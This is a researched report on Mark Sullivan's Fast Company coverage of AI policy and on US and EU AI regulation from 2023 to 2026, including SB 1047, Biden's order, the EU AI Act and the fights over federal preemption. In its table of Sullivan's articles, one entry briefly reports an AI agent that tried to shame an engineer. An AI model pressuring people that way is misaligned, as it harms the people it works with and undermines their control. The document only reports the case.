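# Mark Sullivan's Fast Company reporting on AI regulation and policy

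## Who Mark Sullivan is and how he covers AI policy

Mark Sullivan is a technology journalist at Fast Company, a US business magazine, where he covers artificial intelligence and writes the AI Decoded newsletter. Since 2023 he has covered efforts by Congress, two presidents and state legislatures to set rules for AI, as well as AI companies' dealings with the federal government. Fast Company also publishes wire stories and outside opinion pieces on these subjects, so not all of its AI policy coverage is his.

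Sullivan came to AI policy from consumer technology. Chris Roush's *Fast Company hired VentureBeat's Sullivan*, from about January 2016, reported that he would be a senior writer covering the large consumer hardware and software companies. He had spent the previous 21 months at VentureBeat, covering Apple and health technology, and before that nearly seven years as a senior editor at PCWorld and its sister site TechHive. In his own VentureBeat profile, *Mark Sullivan*, he also listed CNET and Wired and said he held no financial positions in the companies he wrote about, a statement that covers only his VentureBeat years. Neither account mentions him covering Congress, the courts or a statehouse.

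Sullivan was a senior reporter by November 2025, according to a Fast Company roundup of useful AI newsletters, which the trade association LeadingAge Ohio excerpted as *Five AI Newsletters to Make You Sound Smart Quickly* (2025). The roundup's writer mentions Sullivan's newsletter, AI Decoded, in parentheses and explains that an editor wanted readers to know about it, so the mention is decent evidence of Sullivan's title but not of the newsletter's quality.

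AI Decoded is a weekly email newsletter whose issues also run as ordinary articles on Fast Company's site. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal once again calls Sam Altman's credibility into question* (2026), for example, opens with the newsletter's standard greeting and a sign-up link. Headlines alone don't show which articles began as newsletters, and the count below treats them all alike.

### How much of his work concerns policy

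QOSHE, a site that collects columnists' work, lists 50 articles under Sullivan's name. The oldest is dated November 12, 2025. The newest is labeled "yesterday" and probably appeared around March 19, 2026. The list therefore covers about eighteen weeks, at just under three articles a week. The table sorts all 50 based on their headlines and any summary lines beneath them. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

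| Subject | Number | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI legislation | 2 | The Trump administration's attempt to block state AI laws (Nov. 26); New York's chatbot bill (Mar. 6) |
| The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | 4 | Anthropic's stance on autonomous weapons (Feb. 26); Claude's rise in the app stores (Mar. 3); OpenAI's Pentagon deal (Mar. 5); Silicon Valley's support for Anthropic (Mar. 11) |
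| Nvidia and the White House | 2 | Nvidia's "charm offensive" in Washington (Dec. 10); doubts about Chinese demand (Dec. 11) |
| Other dealings with government | 4 | Apple's removal of ICE-tracking apps (Nov. 22); an app developer's lawsuit over a removal (Dec. 9); federal stakes in private companies (Dec. 20); technology executives on ICE in Minnesota (Jan. 29) |
| Models and products | 13 | World Labs (Nov. 12); Gemini 3 (Nov. 19 and 21); Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov. 25); GPT-5.2 (Dec. 12); ChatGPT Health (Jan. 8); Anthropic's Cowork (Jan. 14); ChatGPT's influence on how people picture AI (Jan. 15); Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb. 6); GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 7); developers on coding agents (Feb. 13); the team behind Codex (Feb. 27); OpenAI's "adult mode" (Mar. 11) |
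| Companies and money | 12 | SoftBank's Nvidia stake (Nov. 12); Jensen Huang on the "AI bubble" (Nov. 20); Apple's AI chief (Dec. 3); Nvidia in healthcare (Dec. 4); OpenAI's position (Dec. 5); Nvidia's rivals (Dec. 5); CoreWeave (Dec. 10); Apple's late start in AI (Jan. 26); Anthropic's Super Bowl ad (Feb. 5); IBM's stock (Feb. 24); Yann LeCun's investors (Mar. 12); chatbot prices (about Mar. 19) |
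| People and their views | 7 | Yann LeCun (Nov. 13, Dec. 18 and Jan. 6); Kimberly Powell (Dec. 4); Sam Altman (Dec. 24); Amanda Askell (Jan. 22); Peter Steinberger (Feb. 18) |
| AI at work and in society | 6 | Trust in AI (Jan. 2); face-swapping scams (Jan. 29); Jeffrey Epstein and technology research (Feb. 4); "AI unless proven otherwise" (Feb. 12); an AI agent that tried to shame an engineer (Feb. 13); slow adoption (Feb. 19) |

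AI legislation is the subject of 2 of the 50 articles. Adding the Pentagon and Nvidia articles makes 8 (16%), and a generous definition that includes every headline about government makes 12 (24%). Two more articles could arguably count as policy. The one on OpenAI's "adult mode" raises the problem of checking users' ages, which legislators also care about, and the Askell interview concerns rules that a company wrote for its own model. Including both would make 14. By any of these definitions, Sullivan mainly reports on AI products and companies, and turns to policy in response to events.

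From the start of January to February 25, only one of Sullivan's 19 headlines was about government, the one on ICE in Minnesota. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic became public, five of his seven headlines from February 26 to March 11 were about government.

These numbers come from a listing that may be incomplete and that covers only eighteen weeks of Sullivan's work on AI policy, which goes back to 2023. Counting headlines can also miss policy coverage, because a newsletter issue with a product in its headline may have an item about a bill further down. The proportions are probably right for that winter, but they are weak evidence about other periods, such as the months in 2024 when California was debating its own AI safety bill.

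### Report, analysis and interview

Sullivan writes about policy in three forms, and they call for different kinds of trust.

Sullivan's plainest pieces are news reports, such as *New York lawmakers want AI chatbots to stop pretending to be doctors or lawyers* (March 6, 2026). He starts with what the bill would do, then gives its number, its sponsor and the 6–0 committee vote that advanced it toward the Senate floor. He lists the fifteen professions it covers, from medicine to land surveying, and compares the bill with laws in four other states. Nearly all of this can be checked against public records. About one paragraph is interpretation. In it, he suggests that legislators are moving from transparency rules toward making companies liable for harmful advice, which he calls "arguably more consequential".

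The second form is analysis under a headline that passes judgment, such as the March 5 article on OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Sullivan cites reports that Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon two days earlier. He finds it odd that OpenAI's lawyers so quickly secured guarantees that Anthropic's lawyers had failed to get in weeks of talks. He writes that the sequence "strongly suggests" OpenAI accepted the non-binding language that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic at the last minute, or something close to it. This is a reasonable inference, but it rests on timing and Altman's public statements, not on the text of the contract. The headline's charge of double-dealing is easier to support than the claim about what the contract contained.

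Magazine editors commonly write or rewrite headlines, so the wording of a headline may not be Sullivan's even where the argument is. This matters most for the bluntest headlines. The January 29 article on technology executives and ICE, excerpted in Briefly's *Big Tech CEOs' tortured statements on ICE in Minnesota*, had the phrase "an industry captured by Trump" in its headline. The excerpted passages are much drier. They recount two fatal shootings by ICE agents in Minneapolis and name the executives who had so far kept silent.

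Of the eight headlines on legislation, the Pentagon and Nvidia, five contain a verdict or a prediction. In these, the administration's move against state laws is "dicey", Anthropic's stance on weapons "could prove out of step with modern war", Altman's credibility is in question, Nvidia's lobbying "has paid off big", and China "may not be buying". Readers who follow AI policy through Sullivan therefore get a good deal of argument along with the news.

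The third form is the interview, in which Sullivan gives most of the space to someone else. He devoted his entire newsletter of January 22, 2026, *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, to one conversation. A day earlier, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. The document has no legal force.

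The interview also explains how a written constitution can change a model's behavior. Anthropic has the model write large amounts of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of by people. Some of this data describes invented situations where the constitution might be relevant, and the model works out what following the constitution would mean in each. Other data teaches the model what the constitution contains. The model is also given the full constitution and judges which of several candidate answers comply with it. Anthropic then uses reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards preferred outputs, to move the model's behavior toward those answers.

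This is useful, and Askell is about as good a source as exists for what Anthropic meant to do, but an employee's account can't settle much about whether the method works. The full headline is also slightly wrong to call Askell "the lead author", since Anthropic lists both Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the constitution's lead authors.

### Who can make AI rules in the United States

Most of the disputes Sullivan covers are about who gets to set AI policy. Congress can pass AI laws for the whole country under its power to regulate interstate commerce. States can legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents under what lawyers call the police power. They have used this power heavily, introducing 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacting 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). The president can sign or veto what Congress passes and issue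 executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke.

An executive order can't simply cancel a state law. The order the White House was drafting against state AI laws in November 2025 relied mainly on lawsuits against the states and conditions on federal grants. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) judged that this would have far less force than legislation. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray of the order Trump eventually signed, concludes that the order's success is far from certain and that the administration's likely legal theories may run into serious trouble in court.

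Congress has a stronger tool in federal preemption, which lets federal law override state law on the same subject. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, trace it to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Preemption can arise because a state law conflicts with a federal one, because Congress intends to occupy a whole field alone, or because Congress explicitly writes it into a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. Where the wording is unclear, courts may presume that state law stands unless Congress showed a "clear and manifest purpose" to displace it. How strongly that presumption applies to express preemption is disputed.

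A moratorium is a proposed ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. The House passed the best-known version, a ten-year ban, in May 2025, but the Senate later stripped it out. It was an unusual form of express preemption because it didn't replace the state rules it blocked with federal AI rules. Opponents thought states would lose their safeguards and get nothing in return. Frazier and Thierer, who favor limits on state AI laws, reply that states could still have applied their general consumer-protection, civil-rights and product-defect laws to AI, provided they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. They also point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped certain state taxes on internet commerce without creating a federal substitute.

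The disagreement is over whether general laws are good enough for harms that AI causes. New York's chatbot bill is a fair test case. It singles out AI and creates a new liability for companies that operate chatbots, so a moratorium like the 2025 one would probably have blocked it, leaving New Yorkers with a complaint about a chatbot's medical advice to rely on whatever older law applied.

The bill would also create a private right of action, which would let injured people sue for themselves instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Holland & Knight (2026) single this out as the bill's meaningful departure, because state regulators would no longer be the main gatekeepers. Sullivan's report in Fast Company defines the term as a "civil suit", which is close enough for a news story, though strictly it means the right to bring one. He compares the bill with California's AB 489, a 2025 law against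 AI systems that pass off their information as coming from licensed health professionals. That law has no private right of action, so a misled patient must depend on a state healthcare board to act.

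## From the 2023 hearings to the repeal of Biden's order

Between May 2023 and January 2025, politicians in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento tried four ways of regulating advanced AI. Senators heard proposals to license the most capable models, President Biden ordered developers to report on them, the European Union adopted a general AI law, and California's legislature passed a safety bill called SB 1047. Only the European law is still in force. Sullivan's QOSHE listing starts in November 2025, after these events, and no earlier article of his about them has turned up, so his views at the time are unknown.

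### The Senate hearings

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman asked Congress to license his own industry at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested licensing or testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Under questioning, he proposed that a new federal agency grant and revoke licenses, that models be required to pass tests for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, and that outside experts audit the results.

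Licensing is a strong tool because a company has to wait for permission before it releases a model. If the company only has to report, it can release the model while officials are still reading the paperwork. If it only faces lawsuits, it can release the model and risk being sued.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that the other two witnesses wanted different things. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, favored a safety review before release, like the one drugs go through. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what IBM calls "precision regulation", which means regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Much of the argument over the next two years was about whether to regulate models or their uses.

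Senators liked Altman. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, calling him "night and day compared to other CEOs". The same article argued that the licensing plan wasn't ready to become law. Other critics suspected self-interest. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that companies like OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. That worry is reasonable, since the cost of getting a license is harder for a small company to bear, but a high enough threshold for requiring one would exempt nearly every startup. Licensing would be harder to apply to free, downloadable models, because no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

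The subcommittee held two more hearings that year. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) has the transcript of the July 25 hearing, where the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he recommended mandatory testing of new models. The subcommittee subtitled its September 12 hearing "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). By then Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had published a framework that included an independent licensing body.

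Congress never enacted it. Altman next testified in May 2025, at a hearing about beating China, and Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down". His emphasis was nearly the reverse of what it had been two years earlier, though he had not renounced all rules.

### Biden's order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, while Congress was still holding hearings, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to more than a hundred pages and gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Most of it concerned the government's own work. The important exception was a requirement that large AI developers share their safety tests with the government. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) puts this requirement at the top of its summary.

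The duty applied to companies training, or planning to train, what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training runs, and how they were protecting them from theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and how they were securing them
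- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. In practice no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, so it would take some weeks.

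A president needs a statute's authority to command private companies. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defense. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that this was an abuse in his testimony for the hearing "White House Overreach on AI". He said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law meant to encourage production into a means of restricting it.

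He had a point about the law's purpose, but he overstated how the order used it. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, and the order's reporting requirement relied on that power. The requirement didn't let officials stop a training run or block a release, even if a company reported alarming test results. The order was far weaker than the licensing Altman had asked for in May. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported within days of the signing that experts had unanswered questions about how it would work in practice. Some of those questions were never answered. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

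Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after his inauguration. This ended companies' duty to report training runs and test results, and removed the basis for the unfinished Commerce rule. Companies could still share test results voluntarily.

Separate Biden directives, which required federal agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them, outlasted the order for a while. Trump's replacement order, signed three days after the repeal, directed the White House to revise and reissue them, according to Fortune (2025). It also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The administration said it repealed Biden's order because it had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. That is hard to believe of the reporting duty, which applied to a handful of the world's richest developers and mostly required information they already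 had.

The administration partly reversed course in June 2026, when Trump announced a policy of reviewing frontier models with voluntary participation. OpenAI and Google both called it an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but told Fortune (2026) that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Warner is right that the two policies share an aim, but Biden's was compulsory, and companies with something to hide are the most likely to opt out of a voluntary review.

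### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches that the Senate witnesses had disagreed about. It sets rules for uses of AI, graded by risk, and separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 on March 13, 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*), and it entered into force that August. It applies to American companies that offer their systems in Europe.

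Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the law is built on Europe's product safety system. A manufacturer of lifts or toys has to show that the product meets certain requirements before selling it in Europe, and the Act treats a high-risk AI system in much the same way. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that duties also vary with a company's role. The company that develops a hiring tool (a "provider") has more duties than the employer that uses it (a "deployer").

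| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start date in the original Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Screening job applicants; credit scoring; running critical infrastructure | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, and a check that the system complies before it goes on sale | August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules |
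| Uses that need disclosure | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI; label the content | August 2, 2026 |
| Other uses | Spam filters | Almost none | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations | All of the above, plus testing for dangerous behavior, reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity | August 2, 2025 |

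The systemic-risk rules are the closest European counterpart to Biden's reporting duty, but they are stricter in two ways. Their computing-power threshold is a tenth as high, and they require developers to reduce the risks they find as well as disclose them. Like Biden's order, they don't require a license.

The law's timetable has slipped. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was expected to propose delaying key parts of the law by a year, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The proposal, published that month, would let the main high-risk rules wait until as late as December 2027. Other parts stayed on schedule. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, from mid-2026, listed enforcement powers and transparency rules among the matters coming due on August 2, 2026. From that date the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose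 models, who had been under legal duties for a year but faced little risk of a penalty. The newsletter also reported that the Commission was still consulting, until June 23, on draft guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk. Companies could hardly have prepared without knowing whether the rules applied to them, so August 2026 is not a reliable date for the high-risk tier.

### California's SB 1047

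State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it became the most fiercely contested AI bill in the country. It regulated models themselves and contained almost no rules on how they were used. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered a modified version of such a model if the developer had spent more than $10 million on further training. News reports often misstated the $100 million threshold. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* described it as $100 million "in data", and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* described it as what a model costs "to use". ABC also reported that no model had yet reached the threshold.

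Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill defined critical harms narrowly, and GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"* gives mass-casualty events and cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage as examples. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

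The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum penalty for any model that met the main threshold would therefore have been at least $10 million, a modest sum for a company able to train one.

Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which would have set up a state body to oversee developers. Amendments in August replaced that body with a board that had much narrower tasks, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Pluribus News reported that the amendments were meant to calm industry critics. Opposition in the legislature grew anyway.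 The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate, which had passed an earlier version 32–1, agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day.

Three of the four best-known developers opposed SB 1047. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google sent lawmakers a similar warning, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The companies mainly argued that the federal government should set safety rules and that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI rather than developers. OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony of the year before, since SB 1047 was milder than licensing. Its defense is that Altman had asked for a federal agency. Wiener replied that he would support federal legislation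 but, correctly, that Congress had been slow to regulate technology.

Anthropic was the partial exception. According to Fortune (2024), it asked for changes, got several of them, and then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" and that it could comply. It stopped well short of endorsing the bill and still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous to us", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists the newspaper's own editorial board among the backers.

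### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that California might have to act before a catastrophe happened and without waiting for Congress. But he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when doing something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

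Supporters found the first reason hard to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted that Newsom was in effect rejecting the bill for not going far enough. Few of the people who had lobbied for a veto wanted a bill that reached smaller companies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech", although the bill exempted nearly all small developers and much of big tech had fought it.

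Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* attributed the veto to industry pressure. The industry did pressure Newsom, and the demand for use-based rules in his message resembles what the companies had been asking for. That doesn't prove the pressure caused the veto, because he could have sincerely held the same view, as IBM's witness presumably did in 2023.

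The supporters' better reply is that new abilities have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most computing power, and cheaper models have matched them later. If a future model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the first such model will probably be among the largest of its time, and only its developer will be able to test it before others have access. Rules about uses come too late, since a person planning an attack won't register as a high-risk deployer. On this view, a size threshold is an easy way to find the few models worth checking, and the argument doesn't assume that small models are harmless.

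This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models but weaker for specialized ones, where Newsom had found a real gap. Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for biological models because even a fairly small one might be dangerous, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. Fixed thresholds also go out of date as training gets more efficient, although the bill allowed the state to revise its definition from 2027. These are better reasons to amend the bill than to have no law at all.

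Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 of 40 votes, which would have been enough, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly were six short, and legislators did not attempt an override. Newsom asked a group of academics to study the risks of leading models. The group included Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs and had publicly opposed the bill. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models, also by Wiener, that relies mainly on disclosure.

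## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and the attorney general can seek no more than $1 million per violation.

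Even this was more than the White House wanted states to do. In November 2025, Sullivan wrote about its attempt to stop them, and in March 2026 he wrote about a New York bill on chatbots.

### Two defeats in Congress

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws in the spring of 2025, before SB 53 passed. The ten-year moratorium that the House approved in May was an outright ban. Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked losing federal broadband funds, which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, put at $42 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists among the opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks as politically far apart as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress.

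The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, during a 27-hour voting session described in Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states ability to regulate AI*, so even Ted Cruz of Texas, one of the moratorium's main backers, voted to remove it. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators oppose preemption in general.

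In November the administration tried again, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. Congress reliably passes the bill, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump publicly asked for an AI provision on November 18. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the push, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Sullivan's *Inside the Trump administration's dicey play to block states from regulating AI* (November 26, 2025) covers this effort.

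The negotiators worked in private and considered more than one version of the text. Some proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). A source told TechCrunch that the talks were about narrowing the clause so that states might keep their authority over children's safety and transparency (*The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). Republican leaders also considered combining the clause with new federal rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). The differences mattered because an exception for transparency might have saved most of SB 53.

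The objectors in Sullivan's article include the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey. In a November 20 letter to fellow Democrats, Markey and Warren (2025) warned that the clause could stop states from fighting deepfakes, protecting children online, preventing algorithmic discrimination and slowing the rise in electricity prices. They called it a "multi-year holiday from state oversight". The text was still changing, so their list is best read as what a broad version could have done. They made a stronger tactical point that the defense bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats, whereas the July budget bill had needed only a simple majority. They asked their colleagues to vote against the whole defense bill if it included the moratorium.

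Sullivan's article also cites Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, who compares the moratorium to Section 230. That provision of a 1996 law stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue that person but generally not Facebook. The closest parallel is that Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws. Like Section 230, the moratorium would protect a young industry from the states before anyone knew what harm it might do, and Section 230 has proved very hard to change since. The analogy is looser on liability, because Section 230 permanently blocks whole categories of lawsuit, while the best-known moratorium would have expired after ten years and, on its supporters' reading, left people free to sue under general laws.

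Much of the opposition that mattered came from Republicans. Nusca (2025), in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*, listed Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley among the objectors. More than 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, also urged Congress to drop the idea, according to MeriTalk. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported on December 1 that congressional leaders wouldn't let the dispute stop the defense bill. Scalise conceded the next day that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, and House leaders dropped it. The outcome fit the word "dicey" in Sullivan's headline from six days earlier.

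### Trump's order of December 11

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) contains the administration's fullest case for preemption. In it, Trump argues that regulation by each state creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. Technology companies had also argued to Congress that state rules would slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors.

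The patchwork argument is the best of these. A small company that sells hiring software nationwide would have to follow each state's definition of discrimination, paperwork requirements and deadlines, while a large competitor could spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. The argument is weak against SB 53, though, because that law puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. It also supports having one national standard, and Congress had not produced one by December 2025. DeSantis made this objection in an X post quoted in E&E News's *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. He wrote that blocking the states for ten years without any federal scheme would be "an AI amnesty".

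Trump gave several agencies tasks under the order:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make the states on it ineligible for part of their remaining broadband money as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.
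- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The FTC's task rests on the theory that a state discrimination law requires companies to mislead customers, which federal law forbids, if it makes a model change an accurate answer. Trump's example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but he claims only that it "may even" force false results. As passed in 2024, that law required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It didn't specify what a model should answer. The theory about state borders is also shaky. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

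An earlier draft singled out California's AI safety law, SB 53, along with Colorado's, according to The Decoder's *Trump drafts executive order to block states from passing their own AI laws*. The final order names only Colorado, but SB 53 is still an obvious target because the Commerce Department must look for laws that compel disclosures in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosures. California also has the most to lose overall. It has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

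The order's exemptions limit only the bill that the White House was to draft for Congress. They cover child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, with room for other topics. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud, according to Fortune (2026), but nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

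The order has had some effect on state legislatures even without a court ruling. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and that a broad AI liability bill in Missouri ran into trouble because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funds. Legislators have to decide whether to risk the money long before a court rules on whether Washington can withhold it. The threat seems to have worked best in Republican states. This is awkward for the administration because Republican officials there had been some of its most useful critics. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the idea of a ten-year lockout "really, genuinely scary" in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

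### Preemption bills in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative recommendations the order had called for. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists child safety, data center construction, scams and national security among the framework's topics. The framework is not binding. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its preemption as targeted and note its warning against "open-ended liability", which many companies fear from lawsuits over chatbots.

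Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had co-sponsored the July amendment against the moratorium, released her own draft two days before the framework came out. Alston & Bird found the two broadly similar but noted differences on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn, whose support the White House needed, also proposed repealing Section 230, which provides the kind of protection that Kleinman had warned about.

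On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Certain developers would have to address risks before releasing their models. The proposal was a better deal for the states than the 2025 moratorium because it was shorter and included some federal rules. A safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and key members of both parties criticized it harshly. Within four days, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the proposal was unlikely to be the main AI bill of this Congress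 because the White House and its allies were preparing their own package. A spokesperson said that package was not "blanket pre-emption".

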